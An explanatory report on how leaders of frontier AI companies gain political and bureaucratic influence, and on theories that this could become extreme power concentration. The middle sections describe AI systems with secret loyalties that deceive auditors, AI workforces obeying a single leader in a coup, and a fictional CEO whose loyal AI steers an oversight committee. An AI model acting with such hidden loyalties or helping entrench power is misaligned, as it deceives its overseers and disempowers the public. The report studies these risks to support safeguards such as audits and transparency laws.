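# How leaders of frontier AI companies gain political and bureaucratic influence, and whether it could concentrate power

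## What political and bureaucratic influence means for AI companies

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need things that only governments can give or withhold. Their leaders therefore lobby, pay for election campaigns, advise presidents, sell to government departments and sometimes take public office. In the late summer of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX each told President Donald Trump that they objected to a planned AI regulator that the industry would fund. The plan stalled, and people familiar with the matter credited those conversations, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

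Political influence is influence over elected officials and elections. Bureaucratic influence is influence over who gets a government post, who sits on an advisory body, how an agency words a rule or technical standard, and which supplier wins a contract. The two can conflict. For example, Demis Hassabis of Google, the main advocate of a proposed regulator, had spent weeks presenting the idea to White House staff, and its opponents took their case to the president.

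### Influence, resources and accountability

Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Power-seeking is any conduct that increases that ability, whatever the motive. An executive who tries to gain a say over AI rules is therefore seeking power whether he fears a catastrophe or wants to protect next year's revenue. Outsiders can rarely establish his motive, but meetings, donations and appointments leave evidence.

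Having influence, using it to gain resources, and escaping accountability are different things, though public debate about AI companies tends to conflate them. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on, illustrates the difference. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) recounts how Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cultivated a close relationship with Trump, which gave him influence. In December 2025, after Huang had lobbied for months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, so his influence gained the company a resource, access to a market. But Nvidia did not escape accountability. In November 2026, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records, the Commerce Department issued a rule to address a loophole in its chip controls, and committees in both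 houses of Congress scheduled Huang to testify.

A company's leaders would escape accountability if no court, legislature, electorate, board or rival could make them answer for a decision or undo it. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on republican political theory, treats power to intervene in political life without popular accountability as a form of domination. It holds that multinational technology companies already have some of this power, because no single national public can call them to account. In republican theory, even a company with good intentions dominates people if they have no way to check it.

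Power concentration is a process by which a few people come to decide matters that many people or institutions used to decide. It comes in degrees, and much of it is familiar from monopolies and authoritarian governments. Researchers worry most about a narrower, extreme version. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company could win every lobbying fight for ten years and still not meet this definition, provided that voters could reverse its victories at the next election. Whether a company can use influence and resources to move from ordinary to extreme power concentration is disputed.

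### The leaders and the companies around them

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic. Sundar Pichai runs Google. Hassabis was chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in June 2026, and by September the Wall Street Journal called him chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Zuckerberg runs Meta. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president since January 2026, was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, according to the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models, through his rocket company SpaceX.

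Most of these people attended a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg among the guests, along with Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Huang sat to the president's right and Musk to his left.

The leaders of AI companies disagree about AI's risks and how the government should oversee it. Amodei had called that month for leading firms to slow development, and Altman and Musk had also said that safety measures needed time to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House in May to put off an executive order on AI oversight that OpenAI supported. According to The Business Times' *How Silicon Valley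 brought its AI fight to Washington* (2026), lawmakers can no longer treat technology companies as one lobbying bloc.

Huang's inclusion reflects how much the model developers depend on hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. Investors matter because a venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in many AI start-ups at once, has its own views on what the law should require of them, and has money to spend on elections.

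Chipmakers and investors should still be counted separately from frontier AI companies. A chipmaker profits from every company that trains models, including foreign ones, so an export ban that reduces Nvidia's sales may protect an American developer's lead. An investor in small companies may oppose a safety rule that a large company could easily afford. Counting them together would credit Amodei or Altman with lobbying that they may have opposed. The distinction also matters for the more extreme scenarios, which depend on who controls the most capable models. Google is hard to classify because it trains frontier models, designs chips and rents out computing capacity.

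### What governments control

What the companies want from governments falls under a handful of headings.

- Rules on releasing models. A government can require tests before release, or delay it. Zuckerberg has argued that even a month's delay would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. For now the main federal commitments are voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a White House accord under which, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.
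- Liability, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).
- Export licences for chips. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, as Lau and colleagues report.
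- Energy and land. Data centres need sites, building permits and connections to the electricity grid, and much of that lies with states and local authorities. Trump has defended the centres even though polls show that most Americans oppose them in their own communities.
- Contracts. Governments are large customers, and a customer can set terms or walk away. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, has made this concrete.
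- Antitrust and consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices both. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify.

### How the companies seek influence

Lobbying is the most routine channel. Employees, hired firms and trade groups meet legislators and officials, draft text and write letters. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, unsuccessfully asked the governor to veto it. Companies and their leaders also give election money to candidates, parties and outside groups. According to the Journal, Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him. Some gifts are neither lobbying nor election money. For example, Huang has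 given money towards Trump's new White House ballroom, and the White House has named Meta as a donor.

Officials have complained to AI executives that they struggle to build a consensus while chief executives bypass them and contact the president directly. Trump also initiates contact himself. According to Mint, which cites a Politico report, he placed the August call to Zuckerberg about the regulator.

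Other channels put people from the industry inside the government. Sacks, a venture capitalist with investments in AI, advised the White House on AI until March 2026 as a special government employee. These temporary federal appointees may keep outside work and follow modified ethics rules. His firm had to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. He then took an advisory role as co-chair of a presidential council. A full-time public office carries more authority than either of these roles, because its holder can sign decisions as well as recommend them.

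Expertise is the hardest channel of influence to object to. Some White House aides have had to learn about AI on the job and have asked people in the industry how things work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests models for safety has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. An official with no other source of expertise will adopt a company's description of the problem along with its facts. Providing expertise therefore overlaps with agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and options that policymakers consider before they decide anything. In interviews with 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 and advocacy in 13. These counts reflect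 what the experts noticed and don't measure how well each channel works.

### The American institutions involved

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a president can drop a draft after a single conversation, which partly explains why direct access to the president is so valuable. An order is weaker than a statute because the next president can revoke it and it cannot by itself override state laws.

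Technology companies have pressed for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, because states have been writing AI rules while Congress has not. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

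The effect of federal preemption on state AI laws depends on its form. A federal ceiling would stop states from going further than Congress, while a floor would let stricter state laws stand. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed rewriting the leading House bill to move it toward a floor. At a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of CCIA argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

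Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a White House body that writes reports but cannot make rules. Trump has commissioned it to report on the risks of AI, so its members will help shape early descriptions of those risks.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In practice, it buys advertisements for or against a candidate.

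Federal law also requires lobbyists and the organisations that employ them to file quarterly reports listing their clients, the issues they lobby on and the money involved. Lobbyists don't have to disclose which side of an issue they took. The reports also omit some lobbying, because an in-house employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time. A chief executive can therefore call the president occasionally without registering.

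### Capture and ordinary advocacy

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Advocacy is an activity that may or may not lead to capture. Wei and colleagues similarly accept industry participation as an important part of making policy, and speak of capture when industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare.

Some scholars define capture more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose broad definition covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Under that definition, all successful lobbying counts as capture, so the term no longer distinguishes a company that corrected a technical mistake in a bill from one that gutted the bill. The narrower definition is hard to apply to AI because anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public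 interest required, and people disagree about that.

Critics worry both that AI companies will weaken regulation and that they will use it against competitors. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some policy goals over others. Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that serve as a "moat" against competitors, and Vice President JD Vance has said that frontier companies' pleas for regulation feel to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". Both of the regulator models that Washington was considering in September 2026 would have been industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). That arrangement invites regulatory capture, though it has a precedent in American stockbroking, where brokers have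 long answered to an industry body that a federal agency supervises.

### The main positions

*The Closing Window* (2026) treats company influence as part of a route to extreme power. It argues that AI companies will probably grow richer and politically stronger, lobby against restraint, and perhaps use their own systems to persuade the public, until governments can no longer restrain them. Another view is that this is ordinary interest-group politics, in which the companies fight one another and often lose, as they did in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A more practical defence is that contact with companies gives officials the expertise they need, since they cannot write sensible rules for systems that only a few companies understand. A fourth view is that the state has more power than the companies,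 because it can refuse licences, open investigations and cancel contracts. For example, in November 2026, after Huang had resigned and Nvidia's board had said that it did not intend to bring him back, Trump and Vance pressed the directors, and the board reinstated him within a week.

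## Theories of how political influence could become lasting control

Voters, courts and rivals can still undo most of the influence that AI companies have gained so far. Several writers have suggested how it could become permanent, and together their arguments describe a feedback loop. A company with more capable AI earns more money, and the state comes to depend on it. Both give the company influence, which brings it lenient rules, government contracts and computing power (compute). These help it build still more capable AI.

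### The feedback loop, link by link

An AI company first has to turn capability into revenue. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the world's annual spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion. Companies whose systems could do most of that work might eventually collect a similar sum. That would require AI that replaces workers instead of assisting them, and customers who have no cheaper alternative that is nearly as good. If several companies sell similar systems, competition will lower prices, and customers will get much of the gain. Separately, the state will depend on a particular company only if it has no second supplier. A ministry that can switch models within a month depends only on the industry as a whole.

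Revenue and dependence must then produce influence. Money pays for lobbyists and campaigns, and a government that gets much of its tax revenue from a few firms has reason to keep them happy. Hadshar thinks AI could also make lobbying more effective, for instance by tailoring an approach to each member of Congress, though she says it isn't yet clear how powerful such techniques will be. This step fails if other well-funded groups lobby for the opposite, as rival AI companies already do, or if voters punish politicians who take the money. Dependence can also backfire, because officials who cannot do without a company may decide to regulate it tightly or take it over.

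To turn influence into rules, contracts or compute, a company has to persuade someone with the authority to grant them, and the decision has to last. A new administration can revoke an executive order or let a contract lapse. Even a decision that stands may yield little. For example, none of the chips licensed for Chinese buyers had shipped by May 2026.

Finally, those gains have to increase the company's capability faster than its rivals'. An exclusive contract might do this, and so might a restriction that burdens only competitors, but a rule that lets every developer release models sooner doesn't widen anyone's lead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought, lists lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a leading developer could prolong a temporary advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar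 also expect AI to automate the research that improves AI, so that a small lead could grow quickly. If automated research runs into diminishing returns, or rivals copy the results within months, the lead will shrink again.

A company's advantage grows only if each cycle of the loop leaves it with more than it had before. Suppose a company starts with an advantage of 10, in any unit. If rivals, courts and elections leave it with 80% of its advantage after each cycle, that advantage falls to 8, then to 6.4, and keeps shrinking. If each cycle leaves it with 120%, the advantage rises to 12 and then to 14.4. None of these writers estimates the real ratio for any company, and it could differ from one decade to the next.

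A growing loop gives a company influence, but that influence becomes lasting control only if the people who could reverse the company's gains lose the means to do so. The theories differ mainly on how that would happen.

### Why coups have needed many people

Rulers need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. According to Forethought, this dependence naturally spreads power through society. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they rarely did so in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

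A coup can have very few active plotters. According to 80,000 Hours, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such plots succeed only if thousands of soldiers whom the plotters never recruited stand aside, whether from confusion, fear of bloodshed or a belief that the plotters have already won.

AI labour could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. A leader would then no longer have to persuade those people, and strikes and resignations would lose their force. Davidson and his co-authors are describing systems far more capable than those that existed when they wrote in April 2025. These systems would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and could also control robots capable of replacing soldiers.

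One of the three risk factors they identify is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. A head of state could argue that military AI should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and its developers might never settle whether his orders or the law come first. The authors don't expect such obedience by default, since the public and the armed forces would scrutinise these systems. But they worry about wars and emergencies, when governments deploy systems quickly and ask fewer questions.

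Another route to lasting control is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. The authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. Outside auditors might miss the deception if the company gave them too little access or had much better AI than theirs. The authors also say that in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that hiding it in a prominent model would have been very difficult.

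Exclusive access to the most capable AI systems is dangerous even where governments and armies make little use of AI. A few executives or officials might keep these systems to themselves, on grounds of security or productivity, and use them to plan political strategy, spread propaganda or break into computer networks. The authors expect the number of frontier developers to fall as training costs rise, and think a government might merge the remaining projects into one.

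### Where political influence enters

Most of these routes depend on a government decision. The paper describes four ways to use military AI in a coup, three of which require the state's armed forces to have already deployed it. Someone in government therefore has to buy the systems, choose a supplier and decide who can command them. A company with influence over those choices could press for fast deployment, an exclusive contract or lighter testing. Even if its reasons were commercial, it might leave the state exposed to whoever controls the systems.

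Procurement matters most when one company is well ahead. The armed forces might have no other adequate supplier, and they might also have to rely on that company to check its own products, because nobody outside it would have the expertise. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. This conflicts with the interests of the leading company and of officials who want the best system at the lowest price.

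Political influence could also weaken oversight. When Davidson and his co-authors wrote, no rule required companies to disclose what their unreleased, internal models could do. Several states have since passed transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois, and that they are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Lobbying that delayed or weakened such laws would leave officials less able to notice if one company's AI became dangerously more capable than everyone else's.

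Safeguards inside the AI systems may not help at this stage. Developers can train a model to refuse to assist with a coup, but the paper concedes that some of the misuse it warns about is hard to separate from legal activity such as lobbying. A model that refused to help with lobbying would be useless to many honest customers.

### Concentration that nobody plans

In 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discusses deliberate power grabs, such as coups, alongside two slower processes. These are economic concentration and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning damage to the public's ability to understand events and act together. Unlike a power grab, both can happen without anyone intending to dominate.

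Economic concentration could weaken a government's reasons to serve its citizens. Governments now have a selfish motive to keep people healthy and employed, because healthy, employed people produce more and pay more tax. If AI replaced most workers and AI companies supplied most public revenue, that motive would fade. Workers could be replaced on this scale simply because many employers found AI cheaper. Forethought compares the effect on government to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live off oil or minerals to become less accountable to their people. Elections would continue, and politicians might still care about voters, but they would lose a financial reason to serve them.

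Hadshar considers whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world combined, a more extreme economic route that does require a plan. The country or company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. No company's revenue today is even 1% of world output, so this is a long way off.

Some epistemic damage would be deliberate, since companies and governments have reasons to hide what they are doing. But people could also lose track of events because AI development moves too fast to follow. They might come to rely on AI advisers that favour their makers' interests because nobody thought carefully about how training would skew the advice. Hadshar calls epistemic damage the least studied of her three dynamics and says that parts of her list may not be real problems.

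The dynamics reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to seize control of an institution, and people who don't understand what is happening are slow to resist either. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, that holds three of nine seats on a federal AI council and supplies the council's software. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that the economy will collapse and China will overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Apex gets its way through agenda-setting, without force or any lawbreaking visible to outsiders. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most.

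### A scenario and its political steps

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner published in October 2025, follows a fictional chief executive from company founder to the power behind the presidency. Early in the story he secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself. Much of the rest is politics:

- In weekly briefings with officials, he argues against oversight because it would slow progress and help China.
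- The president creates an oversight committee by executive order and gives him a seat on it. He loses much of his formal authority, but the committee takes advice from his AI.
- The committee and the AI lobby the government to combine all American AI computing power in one project. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, and the government presents the merger as a partnership of equals.
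- Rival chief executives demand an audit and get one. It finds nothing, and officials put their remaining suspicions down to envy.
- An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people until the president has a title and little else.

Several of these steps resemble things executives already do lawfully, such as briefing officials, warning about China and sitting on advisory bodies. In the story, the steps become decisive because one man secretly controls AI that is months ahead of everyone else's. Without that control, a chief executive with the same committee seat and White House post would have a familiar kind of influence, which the president could take away.

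Kastner explicitly assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has. He also assumes that a single company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive is power-hungry enough to use it. He notes that the first two assumptions are in tension, and that many safety researchers doubt the first.

A scenario like this shows that a sequence of events is possible if its assumptions hold, but not that it is likely. Each added detail makes the scenario less probable, even if it makes it more convincing. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems don't take over themselves. Those are personal guesses, the highest is ten times the lowest, and there is no history of such events to check them against.

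A commenter on the online forum LessWrong particularly doubted the political part of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The commenter found it hard to believe that subtle manipulation, such as adjusting social media algorithms, could raise the odds of a takeover more than tenfold, and thought the starting odds were so low that even a tenfold increase would not make success likely. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess, but Kastner's account of public opinion is no better supported.

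### What Amodei says about his own industry

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei warned about concentrated power and ranked the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench it. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to say this about AI companies as the head of one.

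He ranks companies below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would have to do would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. He still includes them because they control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people a day. He thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" those users.

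Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which protects shareholders and guards against fraud, can deal with this. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. He considers the industry's connection to government necessary but wants limits on it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also warns in the essay that the money at stake will tempt AI leaders to play down risks and hide warning signs.

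A month later Amodei told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". He attributed it partly to chance that a few particular people lead these companies (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). His account fits Hadshar's view that power can concentrate without a plan. But it is one insider's impression, and founders who compete hard for money, chips and staff are partly responsible for the concentration.

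Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei has also written that those at the forefront of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. A founder who donates most of a fortune can still decide what the company builds, and large donations also bring influence.

His later policy essay argues that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, limited to four specific risks and with protection against political favouritism. He fears that AI could give someone enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight". He also announces in the essay that Anthropic will put substantial money behind its legislative proposals. That spending is power-seeking by the neutral definition used here, even if the proposals would restrain Anthropic too.

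Critics interpret Amodei's warnings differently. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that his proposals would protect established companies from competition. A climate reporter at The New Republic likens him to fossil-fuel companies that began to echo scientists' warnings once policymakers took those warnings seriously. Amodei told Kamath that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". His motives have little bearing on whether the danger is real. His statements are evidence of what a well-informed executive says he fears, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

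### Rival companies, armed force and divided government

Competition is the most immediate obstacle to one company's dominance. Kastner accepts that a lone group would find it harder to act against government and civil society if several developers stayed close in capability. Hadshar gives three reasons they might: training could become less important than cheaper ways of using models, automated research could speed up progress only modestly, and competition could keep good models available to consumers. In 2026 several companies train frontier models and openly oppose one another in Washington.

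Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that competition lowers the risk without removing it, because an executive or official could exploit a powerful position even among several similar companies. They worry more that government could end the competition. A congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. They acknowledge that a single national project might be more secure and might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also remove the independent developers who could check one another's systems. A forced merger would therefore increase the risk of lasting control more than ordinary lobbying would.

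Unlike any AI company, the state also commands the police and the army. It can arrest executives, seize data centres and cancel contracts, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows it is willing to use its leverage over a supplier. Forethought describes only one military route for someone without access to the state's own AI forces, which is to build a private force quickly and in secret. That route requires AI that can run both weapons research and factories with almost no people, and it is among the most speculative parts of the argument.

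The state's strength offers less protection against its own leaders. Forethought counts company leaders, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Amodei fears there could be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A company might then supply a president's power while its own leaders end up with less influence than before, because a ruler who no longer needs soldiers may not need allies either.

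Divided government is another barrier, especially in the United States. A company that wins over the president still faces Congress, the courts, the states and the next election. The Senate, for example, voted almost unanimously against the industry-backed moratorium on state AI laws. Hadshar notes that democracies rarely become outright dictatorships, and that people who hold power will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening.

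Her reply to this objection, like Amodei's, is mostly about speed. Elections come every few years, and Congress can take as long to pass a law, while AI systems may change radically in that time. In the coup argument, separate branches of government also restrain a president partly through people, such as civil servants who decline an order or officers who ask for it in writing. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed the president, the checks could stop working without any change to the constitution. It is unclear how soon governments might automate such posts, or whether they would be allowed to.

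A would-be dictator would also have to trust his AI systems. Kastner points out that AI that is loyal to a chief executive would look the same from the outside as AI that is exploiting him until it can discard him. A cautious person might not risk relying on it.

### When fear of a power grab becomes a reason for one

People who fear that someone else will seize power may try to seize it first. Hadshar raises this as an objection to her own field, because publicity about the danger could set off a "scramble for power" as each actor tries to pre-empt the others. Kastner's chief executive reasons this way. He wants a good future for humanity but fears that officials will nationalise his company or misuse its technology, so he concludes that he must keep control.

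Some evidence suggests that similar fears have influenced real decisions. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the organisation's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Sutskever and the recipient both worried that a rival might create such a dictatorship, so Sutskever argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which the recipient "could become a dictator if you chose to". The email shows how fear of a dictatorship can help to justify a new AI company, and how an insider can turn the same argument against that company's leaders. It is not evidence that the rival planned to create a dictatorship.

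Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, but he admits that the tools they would need could "be turned inward to create tyranny." He proposes that democracies rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and that fully autonomous weapons get close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. It is hard to know whether a government would keep to those limits if it believed it was losing a race.

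Hadshar's answer is to use less adversarial language and to favour measures that a power-seeker could not easily exploit, such as transparency rules and audits. Publishing detailed plans for seizing power is riskier. These precautions might reduce the danger of a scramble, but only some form of mutual inspection could prove to a frightened leader that rivals are restraining themselves.

### Proposed safeguards and who could remove them

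Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. The first is a set of rules that AI systems should follow the law, that government AI should not serve a party's interests, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second enforces these rules through audits for hidden loyalties, logs of how people use powerful models, and security measures that apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. The third spreads authority by having companies share information about capabilities with legislators from all major parties and with independent auditors, giving boards real power over executives, and giving more than one group access to the strongest systems.

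The authors accept that a leader intent on seizing power might remove these measures, but they give several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of information and authority. A safeguard that takes little of researchers' time is harder to argue against. Many people who would take power if they had the opportunity would not work for years to create it, so preventing the opportunity helps.

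Kastner is fairly optimistic that an appropriately concerned government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves. He thinks this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing harmful goals of their own. He would start with transparency, then add tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at the leading companies.

These safeguards depend on governments to write the procurement terms, fund the inspectors and pass the disclosure laws, and AI companies lobby on all three. 80,000 Hours also warns that closer government supervision of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. For that reason, Forethought wants legislators, courts and outside auditors to share oversight with the executive branch, even where a single agency would be quicker.

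## Studies of lobbying, access and office-holding in other industries

The feedback loop works only if money, expertise or a government post can change what officials decide. Researchers have had little chance to test this for AI companies, whose political campaigns are recent and concern only a few decisions. The best causal evidence comes from older industries such as sugar, trucking and defence, where such tests go back decades.

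The main difficulty in these studies is separating cause from correlation. If sugar growers give money to a senator who then votes for sugar subsidies, the money may have changed her vote, or the growers may have funded her because she already agreed with them. Donations can also look ineffective when they work. If growers give mainly to wavering senators and win some of them over, those senators may still support sugar less often than loyal ones who got nothing. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes both errors. Researchers can avoid them by running a randomized experiment, or by studying an event that the donors didn't control, such as a senator's retirement or a very close election.

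### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Much of this research responds to Stigler (1971), who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His explanation is that the gains from a rule often go to a few companies while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. If a rule raised prices by $3 a year for each of 100 million households and the money went equally to three companies, each company would gain $100 million a year and could afford lawyers, lobbyists and donations to protect that gain. Finding out about the rule would take a household more than $3 worth of time.

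Elections don't easily correct this. People vote every few years and on every issue at once, so a politician who opposes ten such rules gets little credit from voters, while ten industries work to replace her. Companies also have trouble organising, since each would like the others to pay for the lobbying, but small groups can solve this problem more easily than large ones. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this point about group size to the economist Mancur Olson.

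Stigler also predicted that an established industry would rather have the government keep competitors out than give it a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. He thought half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners if new refineries could not have claimed a share. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

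His tests of the theory were modest. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. That fits the theory, but the states differed in many other ways. He also examined when states began to license 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers. More than half of his estimates for licensing were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

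Others have disputed how widely the theory applies. A former regulator, writing in ProMarket, calls Stigler's claim "a kind of fairy tale", because the affected companies opposed the new rules in most of the cases the regulator discusses. According to Chicago Booth, the economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory by treating regulation as a balance between politicians and several interest groups. In that version, an industry can strongly influence a rule and still dislike the result.

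### How much capture there is

Stigler's idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews a later model of how capture could work, in which a legislature oversees an agency that regulates a company. The company knows its costs, the legislature doesn't, and the agency's job is to find out and report them. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature can set a stricter price limit. The company therefore has a reason to reward the agency for not reporting low costs, which is easier to hide when the legislature has no other source of information.

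Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, quote Dal Bó's judgement that evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture was "scarce", and they found this still broadly correct some years later. They also object to treating capture as all or nothing. Suppose a safety rule gives the public a net benefit of 6. They call it weak capture if industry influence reduces that benefit by 3, because the public is still better off with the rule, and strong capture if the reduction is 8, because the public would be better off without it. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare, and they think companies now press to weaken regulation more often than they use it to exclude competitors.

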